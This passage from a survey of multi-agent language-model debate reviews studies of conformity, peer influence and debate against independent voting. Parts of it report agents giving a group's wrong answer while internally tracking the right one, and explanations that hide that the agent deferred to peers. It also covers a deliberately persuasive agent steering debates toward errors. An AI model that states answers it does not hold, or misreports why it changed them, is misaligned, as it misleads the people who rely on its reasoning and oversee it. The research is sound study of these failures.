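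They also interrupted agents that had just read the round's message and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that would change their answer in a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that would change after a second look without peers. The gap was smaller in Llama (52.4% against 35.4%) and large in Gemma (48.5% against 12.6%). So an agent that writes out why its peers are right has often already switched its answer, and a persuasive-sounding explanation is poor evidence that the peers' arguments persuaded it.

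### Repeated answers and extra text

A peer's bare answer can affect a model both through the answer itself and through the fact that a peer gave it. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated these two effects in six open models, using questions that each model had already answered correctly. When asked again, the models dropped the right answer 10.3% of the time. The rate was 66.5% when the question was preceded by six lines asserting the model's most likely wrong option, with no speaker attached. Crediting the lines to numbered persons lowered the rate to 57.4%, and crediting them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. An option that was not on the answer sheet changed the models' answers only 15.2% of the time, so the effect needs an answer the model could plausibly choose.

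Much of what looks like deference to peers may therefore be a response to text that repeats an answer. The models in this test were small and had to pick an option without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to sway. Shu found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting, a panel of code judges. Having the judges reconsider without seeing their peers' answers reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity, and showing them only their peers' verdicts, without arguments, reproduced 91.5%.

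Long messages can also change answers regardless of their content. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave teams of ten copies of a model two rounds to revise their answers to school word problems with awkwardly large numbers. Some teams read their peers' solutions, some saw only their own earlier answers, and some read solutions to unrelated problems. With Ministral-3-8B, a small model, the vote was right 48.3% of the time after revision without peers, 31.3% after reading unrelated solutions and 20.7% after debate. Irrelevant text alone lowered accuracy by 17 points, so peer pressure cannot explain the whole drop. With Qwen2.5-7B, reading unrelated solutions did slightly better (63.2%) than revision alone (61.0%) or debate (58.8%), possibly because those solutions contained useful arithmetic steps.

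### How much the model matters

When Hao and colleagues repeated their main experiment with two newer models, the balance between the causes changed greatly. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, and a second look changed 11.9% of their answers on these. The corresponding figure for Qwen3-Plus was 74.1%, but only 47.8% of its answers changed when it saw its peers' answers, so the peers seem to have made it less likely to change its answer.

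Peers appear to influence Qwen3-Plus, even though subtracting one rate from the other gives a negative effect. Of the 437 answers the model kept on its second look, it gave up 169 (39%) for a peer's answer. The corresponding share for DeepSeek was 22%. Harmful and beneficial flips were almost equally common in both models (39 and 40 for DeepSeek, 37 and 39 for Qwen3-Plus), so the modest advantage of beneficial flips in GPT-4o may not hold for other models.

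These rates all come from questions on which copies of a model had already disagreed. Another test used 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly, whether or not their copies had disagreed. In each case, three anonymous peers supported a wrong answer and one supported the right answer. GPT-4o gave up its correct answer 5.1% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 2.9%. In the earlier table, GPT-4o agents that had the right answer and one supporter switched 41.6% of the time. Conformity is evidently concentrated on questions where the agent is unsure of its answer, which are also the questions where independent opinions would be most useful to a group.

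### Trying to suppress conformity

Hao and colleagues tried to reduce harmful flips by telling agents to re-evaluate the question independently first and to switch only for a concrete reason, not merely because others had chosen differently. They tested this on 294 agents that had been right, had kept their answer on a second look and seemed most likely to give in. Harmful flips fell from 52.7% to 39.1%, and accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%.

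This test was almost certain to succeed, because the researchers had used the answer key to choose agents that started with the right answer, and any extra stubbornness helps such agents. In a second test, they predicted which agents would switch using only information available after the blind round, such as an agent's confidence and the number of peers who shared its answer. They then gave the instruction to the fifth of agents that this prediction ranked most likely to switch.

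Harmful flips then fell by 1.4 points, beneficial flips by 2.1 points and changes from one wrong answer to another by 5.5 points. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. The prediction ranked agents that would switch above those that would not 80% of the time, but it was much worse at spotting harmful switches (66%). A general instruction to resist peers blocks corrections as well as errors unless there is some way to check the answers themselves.

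### Whether an agent that gives in has changed its mind

So far, a changed answer has meant a change in what the agent writes. People often go along with a group in public while disagreeing in private, and agents can show the same outward pattern. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with an assigned private opinion publicly conformed to the opposite group norm at rates of 64% to 94% across eight models. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the models for disagreement that nobody had assigned.

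The experiment used questions that take two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid, and nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. Each agent first answered alone, and only those that were correct continued. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, as in Solomon Asch's experiments on human conformity, and a moderator asked the agent to answer again. The share that gave in was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

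Ni and Zou tested whether an agent about to write "Rome" still had Spain somewhere in its processing. A language model works through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Ni and Zou took these lists from a set of layers just before the agent began its answer. They translated them into words with the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates from ordinary text how changes in a layer's numbers usually affect the words the model goes on to produce. The lens ranks the whole vocabulary, at least 128,000 entries, by how strongly the layer points to each word.

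A trace of the original premise counted as present if "Spain" was among the top 100 words. The score was the rate of such traces minus the rate at which an unrelated country or city came in the top 100, so zero means no more trace than chance. Among agents that gave in, the score was 85 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3 for Llama. An older reading method scored at most 6 points on the same agents. The traces were mostly faint. With a cut-off at the top 10 words, the score fell to 12 points for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three.

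A trace of Spain in a model's activations does not show that the model still believes the answer is Madrid. The question mentions the Sagrada Familia, and processing those words may bring up Spain whether or not the model goes on to use it. To test whether the premise still mattered, the researchers took agents that had given in and pushed their activations toward the original country or city. This restored the original answer in 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for a push toward an unrelated place. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama, and the researchers chose the strength of the push after seeing the results. The evidence that the abandoned premise could still lead to the old answer is therefore limited to the two Qwen models.

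A missing trace is even weaker evidence. In a control experiment, a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular answer regardless of what they believed. They almost always complied, and the trace dropped to 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0 and 4 in the other models, although no one had given them a reason to change their view. So Llama's near-zero score after it gave in to its peers could mean either that it accepted their answer or that it stopped working out its own.

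Voting by the agents' internal readings was no more accurate than using their stated answers. In free debates among three copies of a model, Ni and Zou counted the candidate answer with the strongest internal trace in each agent as that agent's vote. After one round of discussion, this vote was right 71% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 76% for the stated answers. The stated answers were also at least as accurate in the other three models.

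### What happens when an agent cannot see its earlier answer

In the main experiment, the agent's first answer stayed in the conversation. Ni and Zou reran the experiment with that answer replaced by "(answer submitted)" and changed nothing else.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Trace of original premise, visible | Trace, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
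| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 points | 25 points |

The traces remain in all four models, so an agent can work out the premise again from the question without reading it in its own earlier answer. The jump from 8% to 89% in Qwen3.5-4B has a fairly simple explanation. When the agent's answer is visible, the conversation contains one "Madrid" and three "Romes", and when it is hidden, only the "Romes" are left. Because the agents always gave their most probable answer, a shift from slightly favouring Madrid to slightly favouring Rome would be enough to take them from almost never adopting their peers' answer to almost always adopting it.

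An agent also seems to give its own earlier answer more weight than the same words from another agent. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and then showed it the opposite answer from a fictitious second model. It switched 39% of the time when it could see its first answer and 85% when it could not. When the researchers credited the visible first answer to another model, seeing it made no difference. Batra and colleagues found that relabelling a peer's response as the agent's own, without changing the text, multiplied the odds of that answer by between 2.1 and 3.7 depending on the model. Moving the response to another place in the message had almost no effect.

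The label does not always favour the agent's own answer, as Llama's fall from 90% to 71% suggests. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) paired each agent with one peer and found that, after a disagreement, agents usually took the peer's answer more often than they kept their own. They extended the counting model so that the weight an answer adds depends on whose it is. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. If each answer adds 1, the agent still favours its own, 4 to 3. If the peer's answer adds 3 instead, the agent favours the peer's, 5 to 4. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, removing the labels, so that the agent could not tell which answer was its own, cut the gap between how often it took the peer's answer and how often it kept its own from 61 points to 2.

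Whether agents can see their own earlier answers is therefore an important choice in designing a debate. Two systems that differ only in this respect may reach very different levels of agreement, and if agents cannot see their earlier answers, a unanimous result may mostly reflect whatever their peers happened to say. Showing earlier answers is not always better, however. Every agent in Ni and Zou's experiment started with the right answer, so giving in to peers was always harmful, but seeing its earlier answer could also keep an agent that started wrong from accepting a correction. A system that deletes or summarises old messages to save tokens may also remove an agent's earlier answer unintentionally.

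## Deference to the majority and to the most persuasive agent

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested people with a group of scripted peers who all gave the same answer, like the three who answered "Rome" in Ni and Zou's experiment. Many experiments on how language models respond to a majority borrow his design.

### Asch's line experiments

Asch showed each group a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. The members answered aloud, one after another, in 18 tests. Only one member was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and in most of the tests they all named the same wrong line before the participant answered. The task was easy, yet participants who faced three opponents answered wrongly 33.3% of the time, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). Individuals made between one and twelve errors, and adding more opponents made little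 further difference.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that conformity in Asch's experiment fell from about 32% to about 5.5% when one other group member named the correct line. It is less clear how far these figures apply to people in general, since Asch tested young white male students in 1950s America. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) also notes that some later attempts to repeat the experiment did not find the effect.

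In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. People may conform to gain acceptance or avoid conflict (normative conformity), or because they take the others' answers as evidence about the right one (informational conformity). People who only want to fit in have much less reason to conform when they answer in secret, but secrecy should not change the answers of people who treat the group as evidence.

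### Whether a model can conform to fit in

Informational conformity can apply to a language model whether or not it has an inner life, because a peer's answer is text relevant to the question, which the model can use well or badly. Normative conformity in the strict sense requires a wish for acceptance, which nobody has shown models to have. A model can still reproduce conforming behavior, since it learned from a great deal of writing by and about people who fit in.

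Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested six models for conformity in an imaginary meeting of 20 that had to choose between displaying an apple and a banana. The prompt gave the model a preference and then reported that other members preferred the other fruit. Four models sided with the others more often when the prompt described the ballot as named rather than secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a named ballot but conformed much more when the vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six also conformed more when the others had seen the room and noted its lighting, which gave the models a reason to treat their opinions as evidence.

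A sentence about names or reviews may also hint to the model how the scenario should end. In a text version of Asch's test, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found conformity indistinguishable from zero in every model when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed, but two Llama models still did not. In some transcripts, gpt-oss-120B identified the correct line and then gave the group's answer instead. This looks more like acting out a famous result than yielding to pressure. Ordinary debates contain no ballots or performance reviews, so how well models weigh their peers' answers as evidence matters more there.

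### Models that were perfect alone

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, gave Asch's task to 12 open models that can read images. Each image showed a reference line and two candidates. In two other tasks, the models matched colours or numbers of dots. The researchers kept only images for which a model, working alone, put essentially all its probability on the right answer. They then added up to ten replies from earlier participants, all wrong, and measured the probability that the model would choose the wrong option.

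In most models this probability kept rising as the list grew, in some cases almost to 100%. In a few larger models it levelled off after three or four replies, as it does in people. Conformity also fell when the replies were not unanimous. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the colour task, making a fifth of the replies correct sharply reduced conformity, and an even split nearly removed it. Status had a smaller effect. Replies from "scientists", "judges" or "policemen" raised conformity by about 15% on average, while replies from "kids" or "chatbots" lowered it. Assigning the model and the other participants to the same arbitrary group also raised conformity. Most models conformed more when told in the prompt that others would see their answers.

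The model conformed more on harder images, even though it had answered all of them correctly when alone. A model's confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect on conformity across models. The text version of Asch's test might have produced so little conformity because comparing two lengths written as numbers is easier than comparing two lines in a picture.

The design probably makes models look more pliable than they would be in a debate, because they had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first, and the prompt did not include their own earlier answer. When Ni and Zou hid an agent's earlier answer, three of their four models gave in more often. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, also reports a caution that behaviour resembling human conformity need not come from the same thoughts or motives.

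### BenchForm and the record of the group

Asch's participants learned little about the people around them, but agents that work together for longer can see whether their peers have been right before. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a test with 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, to measure the effect of such a record. Each of 11 models first answered alone and then, in separate runs, answered after six scripted peers, who gave only their answers.

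In two of these runs, the peers all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly. In a "trust" run, the peers gave right answers to five earlier questions and then a wrong answer to the current one. In a "doubt" run, they gave wrong answers to the earlier questions and then the right answer to the current one.

| Model | Wrong answers that right peers corrected | Right answers lost to wrong peers | Right answers lost to wrong peers with a good record | Right answers lost when peers with a bad record were right |
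|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.3% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The smallest Qwen model copied almost anything its peers wrote, while the larger one was much more selective. Llama3-70B gave up three times as many right answers to wrong peers when those peers had a good record. Giving weight to a record is sensible, but it can lead to serious errors. In the last column, peers who had been wrong earlier gave the same right answer that the model had given alone, and Llama3.1-8B still answered wrongly 91.2% of the time. BenchForm counts this as conformity, although the model was moving away from the group. The wrong answers earlier in the prompt may also have set a pattern that the model continued.

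Increasing the number of peers who agreed had a larger effect than lengthening their record, and the jump from five to six agreeing peers was especially large. Qwen2-72B differed, with a single dissenter in the trust run raising its losses from about 30% to about 40%. An ally had the opposite effect on Asch's participants. The dissenter's support may have made the right answer look worse because the script had made that peer wrong on the earlier questions.

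Two models were also asked to explain answers that matched the group's influence. Llama3-70B's explanations acknowledged that influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's in only 7 of 260. An agent's own explanation is therefore a poor way to tell whether it deferred.

BenchForm compares separate runs and doesn't include a second solo attempt at the same question, so some of the losses in the table are answers that would have changed on a second attempt anyway. The multiple-choice format also affects the results. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that, across 23 open models, a unanimous wrong group overturned 22.8% of right answers on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% when the model had to recall a fact without options.

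### Stronger agents in weaker company

In real debates the peers are other models, and one hope for mixed teams is that weaker agents will learn from stronger ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which alone got 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% of MMLU questions right. Teams of three answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with two rounds of debate, and the researchers repeated this five times. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate for six of the ten teams.

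| Team | Common-sense questions | MMLU | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
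| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark, though many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest losses came when a Mistral replaced one of three Llamas. Debate lowered this team's accuracy by 8.0, 8.2 and 6.8 points on the three benchmarks, about twice the drop for three Llamas. After debating, the team did worse on every benchmark than one Llama working alone. The experiment does not trace whose answer each agent adopted, but losses this large are hard to explain unless the Llamas adopted some of Mistral's errors.

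Wynn and colleagues also counted more harmful flips than beneficial ones. Agents that are mostly right have more right answers to lose, so this alone does not show that wrong arguments persuade better. If 80 of 100 answers are right and a tenth of each group flips, there are eight harmful flips and at most two beneficial ones. Agents whose answer no peer shared were the most likely to make a harmful flip. Promising agents a payoff for each correct answer did not help, and in many cases the number of harmful flips rose.

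Debate did help some mixed teams, especially on word problems, where agents can check a solution step by step.

### One agent that sways the rest

An agent that deliberately argues for a wrong answer can do more damage than a weak agent does by accident. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, put one such persuasive agent into debates among language models. It lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, adding rounds, or putting simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably reduce the harm. Letting agents look up documents sometimes made the harm worse, because it could make a flawed argument seem more credible.

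Part of an agent's influence can come from persistence alone. Suppose two agents start with the right answer and a third with a wrong one. In each round, the first two copy the previous answer of a randomly chosen group member, possibly their own, while the third never changes. Each of the two switches in the first round with probability 1/3, so the wrong answer wins the vote with probability

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or 56%.

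This rises to 75% after two rounds and 85% after three. The group eventually becomes unanimous on the wrong answer, because that is the only answer that cannot disappear. In the earlier version of this copying model, everyone could change their answer, and average accuracy stayed constant.

*A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes an agent of this sort, Grok-4.20-Fast, which changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three models in the debate. The other two still cited its reasoning 446 times as grounds for changing a verdict, while Grok cited theirs 27 times. These counts rely on the agents' own explanations, which the BenchForm interviews suggest are unreliable.

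In simulations that Dolan describes, a few agents programmed never to change their opinion brought a whole population of other agents to share it. The population kept that opinion after the researchers removed the programmed agents. The copying model explains why this can happen, since agents can't copy the old answer once no agent gives it.

### Length, fluency and confidence

Stubbornness does not explain why a good model accepts a bad argument. One possible reason is that the error is hard to notice, as in this wrong solution to the tank problem: "On Tuesday a quarter leaks out, which is 50 litres, so 160 − 50 = 110 litres remain. Check: 40 + 50 + 110 = 200." The arithmetic is correct and the check works. The only error is taking a quarter of the full tank instead of the 160 litres left in it.

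A reader who misses the error has to rely on signs that often accompany good reasoning, such as detail, orderly steps and a confident tone. These signs are evidence that an answer is right only if they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose that 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones sounded confident in the text a model learned from. A confident tone then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 90/60, or 1.5. An agent that gave its own answer a probability of 0.6 would lower it to 0.5 because of a peer's confident tone alone. But if its peers are language models that sound confident 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, the correct multiplier is 1, and their tone should not change the agent's belief.

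Ko, Shin and colleagues tested several such signs in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026). One agent made the final decision after reading the answers and reasoning of five peers, some of which the researchers had instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two such peers but collapsed with three, a majority of the five. A single wrong peer had more influence when its argument was longer. When the argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 3 to 4 points on questions about social stereotypes. A 14-billion-parameter version lost about 10 points on the stereotype questions whose text contained enough information to settle the answer. Longer arguments may also contain more claims, so the effect may not come from length alone.

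Peers' skill at arguing had a similar effect. Replacing the smaller model's wrong peers with larger models that were also wrong lowered its accuracy further. Appeals to expertise or formal logic made the 14-billion-parameter model less accurate on difficult exam questions but had little effect on the smaller model. The larger model was apparently easier to mislead this way because it could follow sophisticated arguments better.

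A wrong answer can be more persuasive when it appears to come from a source. In Hu and Qu's experiments, models abandoned 80.4% of their correct answers when a wrong answer appeared as a retrieved reference, compared with 66.5% when it appeared as bare repeated lines. They abandoned 67.7% even when the wrong answer appeared in a supposedly corrupted log.

### Whether errors spread more easily than corrections

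Discussion improves accuracy only if peers correct more of an agent's answers than they corrupt. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) concluded in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that peers mislead agents more readily than they correct them. Four small open models answered 2,500 questions, read answers without reasoning from six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In a second condition all six peers were right, and in a third all six gave the same wrong answer.

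Peers who were unanimously wrong raised the rate of harmful flips by 47.3 points, from 15.6% to 62.9%. Peers who were unanimously right raised the rate of beneficial flips by 18.8 points, from 32.7% to 51.5%. These results conflict with the adjusted comparison by Hao and colleagues, in which corrections were 8 to 9 points more frequent than harmful flips when at least one peer was right.

Much of the conflict comes from the baseline used by Qu and colleagues, a group in which the right answer already had the most support. Moving to six wrong peers removes that support and puts six votes behind one error, while moving to six right peers only adds three votes to the leading answer. The increases of 47.3 and 18.8 points therefore result from changes of different sizes. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, differ by only about 11 points.

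The choice of questions explains more of the difference. Some of the wrong answers in the study by Qu and colleagues were to questions the model did not know how to solve, and seeing only the letter of a peer's answer does not show it how, an explanation they also mention. In the comparison by Hao and colleagues, every agent with a wrong answer had a peer, another copy of the same model, that had found the right one. Such an agent was probably closer to the right answer itself, so seeing a peer's answer could lead it to correct its own.

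The two studies' results are more similar for agents whose answer no peer shared, because GPT-4o agents in that position were also somewhat easier to mislead than to correct. In BenchForm, however, six of the seven Qwen and Llama models with detailed results had a higher rate of corrections than of lost correct answers, even when facing six unanimous peers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 98.2% of corrections and 95.5% of errors, while Gemma-2-9B accepted 5.0% of corrections and 18.4% of errors. The balance depends on the model and the questions, so neither result holds in general.

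The study also tested authority labels such as "team leader". One labelled peer in the baseline group raised harmful flips from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered beneficial ones. In a further test, agents were about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the labelled peers' answer when five peers were labelled than when one was. This difference combines the effects of status and numbers, because all the unlabelled peers backed the opposing answer, so the labelled peers went from a minority to a majority.

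Wrong peers also affect agents that were already wrong. When all six peers agreed on an error, 56.8% of initially wrong agents switched to it, compared with 20.7% in the baseline group. These switches do not change accuracy, but they concentrate errors on one option. If the errors had stayed scattered over several options, the correct answer might have won a vote.

### When following the majority is reasonable

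Deferring to a majority can be the right choice. Suppose an agent and three peers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The agent answers yes and all three peers answer no. Each peer's answer multiplies the odds of "no" by 0.7/0.3, and the agent's own answer divides them by the same amount, which leaves

(0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4.

The probability that the peers are right is therefore 84%, and the agent should switch. If two of the peers copied the third, their three answers count as one, so the odds are even and the agent has no reason to switch.

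An agent that cannot tell whether its peers copied or answered independently should have a level of confidence in them between those two cases. If it thinks there is a one in two chance that they copied, the probability that they are right is only 58%. Asch's participants had good reason to assume that the others had looked at the lines for themselves, since people normally do. The majority was worthless as evidence only because its members were following a script.

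In a debate, this uncertainty grows each round because each revised answer already reflects the others. Batra and colleagues estimated that after a long debate, three agents were worth little more than one independent voter. An agent may not learn this from the messages it receives. Wynn and colleagues used the same wording in every round, introducing the responses as solutions from other agents.

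Knowing where the answers came from might not be enough either. Hu and Qu varied how often a wrong answer appeared and how many speakers gave it, and found that repeating one line could sway a model more than adding speakers who each gave the answer once.

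## Debate compared with independent sampling at equal cost

A group whose members copy each other's mistakes may still be more accurate than one agent working alone, because it produces more answers. To find out whether the discussion itself helps, researchers have to compare debate with independent sampling that uses the same amount of computing. For example, three agents that answer independently and then revise twice produce nine answers, although only the last three count in the vote. A fair comparison is a vote over nine independently sampled answers.

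Debate looks much better when compared with a single agent than with independent sampling that uses the same compute. Suppose each answer is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, as in Condorcet's theorem. A majority vote over nine answers is then right 98.0% of the time. A debate that reaches 93% is 13 points better than the single agent but 5 points worse than the vote. Real copies of a model share many errors, so extra votes add less. Even so, any gain over a single agent combines the effect of discussion with the effect of having more answers.

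The number of answers is only one measure of cost. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, also counted tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and money:

cost = a · (tokens read) + b · (tokens written),

where a and b are the provider's prices. The choice matters because agents in a debate have to read their peers' answers before writing their own.

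### The first critiques

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment by Du and colleagues that had made debate popular. They used the same prompts, the same version of GPT-3.5 and three agents, but tested all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set instead of 100.

| Answers per question | Debate | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
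| 1 | | 76.7% |
| 3 | | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate was over 6 points more accurate than a single answer, close to the 8-point gain originally reported. But it was less accurate than a vote among the same number of independent answers, by 2.1 points after one round of revision and by 5.2 after two. The second round used three more answers per question without improving accuracy, while three more independent answers raised the accuracy of the vote by 2.9 points.

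Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on most of five benchmarks. They compared debates among six agents over three rounds, which produced 18 answers per question, with up to 20 independent answers. The two methods are identical for the first six answers because the first round of debate is blind. After that, independent sampling kept improving while debate gained little. But on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the two methods were about equal.

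To explain the difference, the researchers measured the entropy of each round's answers, which is zero when all answers are the same and rises as they spread out. If six answers split three, two and one, the entropy is 1.46 bits. If five agree and one differs, it is 0.65 bits. Entropy fell with each round of debate, so the vote was taken over less varied answers, whereas independent answers stayed varied.

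Independent sampling also has a limit. In the model of voting that Wang and colleagues use, as the number of votes grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on questions that the language model answers correctly more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong on the others. In the earlier example with trap questions, accuracy falls from 81.5% with three votes to 80.4% with nine. More votes cannot fix an error that most of the answers share, so these are the questions on which discussion would need to do better than voting.

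### Voting with fewer answers than the debate

Choi and colleagues, who proposed the martingale model, also compared debate with a vote over the five blind answers. By their definition of a round, a two-round debate among five agents produces 15 answers and a five-round debate produces 30, so the vote took much less computation. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B when every agent reads every other. The third column averages the results on the five benchmarks that do not consist of calculations.

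| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Other five benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81.4% | 87.1% | 67.2% | 72.1% |
| Debate, two rounds | 76.0% | 88.7% | 70.3% | 73.8% |
| Debate, five rounds | 67.0% | 83.3% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Vote over five blind answers | 99.0% | 94.0% | 69.1% | 76.9% |

Choi and colleagues tried nine debate designs with this model. The two-round debate was the best of them, and the vote beat it by 3.1 points. The vote's whole lead comes from the two calculation benchmarks. On arithmetic, the debates in the table did worse than a single agent, and longer debates did worse still. On the other five benchmarks, the two-round debate beat the vote by 1.3 points, but it used three times as many answers.

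For Llama3.1-8B, the best debate scored 69.9%, which is 7.9 points better than one agent (62.0%) but 2.5 points worse than the vote (72.4%). The two baselines differ even more for the larger Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, where one agent scored 75.7%, the best debate 94.0% and the vote 94.3%. Debate appears to gain 18 points when compared only with the single agent, but it scored 0.3 points below the vote. The single agent's score is also oddly low, since the smaller Qwen model got 87.1%.

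### Twenty-three models and nine answers each

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the broadest test of debate at equal cost. It tested 23 open models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and on writing short biographies of 40 computer scientists. The main comparison was between three copies of a model debating for three rounds, including the blind first round, and a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. A final group debated with assigned personas.

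| Task | One agent | Nine answers and a vote | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 64.6% | 55.6% | 51.8% |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single agent on GSM8K, MMLU and the common-sense questions. It was level with sampling nine independent answers on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, but scored 2.3 points lower on the common-sense questions.

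The biography scores give the share of checkable claims that a panel of other models judged to be true. Independent sampling scored 9 points higher than debate, but this comparison is less reliable. A majority vote doesn't work for biographies, so the researchers pooled the claims from nine independent texts but only three debated ones, and a single bad draft affects the score less when more texts are pooled.

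Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens. The agents wrote about as much as in independent sampling but read roughly ten times as much. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, these figures imply that debate costs roughly 1.7 times as much as independent sampling.

The debates corrected mistakes. Beneficial flips made up 7.6% of all cases and harmful flips 4.0%, a better balance than Wynn and colleagues observed. But independent sampling removed at least as many errors for the same number of answers.

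Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, a vote over the blind answers was right 84.6% of the time. This rose to 87.2% after the agents read each other's answers once, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through three more rounds. Part of the gain from the first exchange may come from the extra computing, because it doubles the number of answers from three to six.

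### Mixed teams and personas

Ferreira and colleagues found that debate scored slightly lower than voting on average even in teams of different models, which might be expected to do better because their members make different mistakes. They built 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. The difference before rounding was 1.04 points, which exceeded the margin of error, and it was 0.93 points on a second set of questions. Debate scored higher in 83 of 320 combinations of team and task. It trailed by the most, 2.9 points, in teams of one middling and two weak models.

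Mixing models still helped. In 19 combinations on knowledge questions, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. In those cases debate gained an average of 13.5 points, and voting without debate gained 16.4. The improvement came from the models' different strengths and did not require debate. Giving the more accurate members more weight widened the vote's lead to 1.35 points.

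Another way to get variety is to give copies of one model different personas. The researchers wrote 50 unusual ones, such as a Zen master who answers in riddles and a forensic pathologist who works backward from a failure. For each model, they picked the set of personas that the model represented most differently. Teams with these personas scored 2.1 to 4.4 points lower than plain debate on common-sense questions and, in teams of three and five, on GSM8K.

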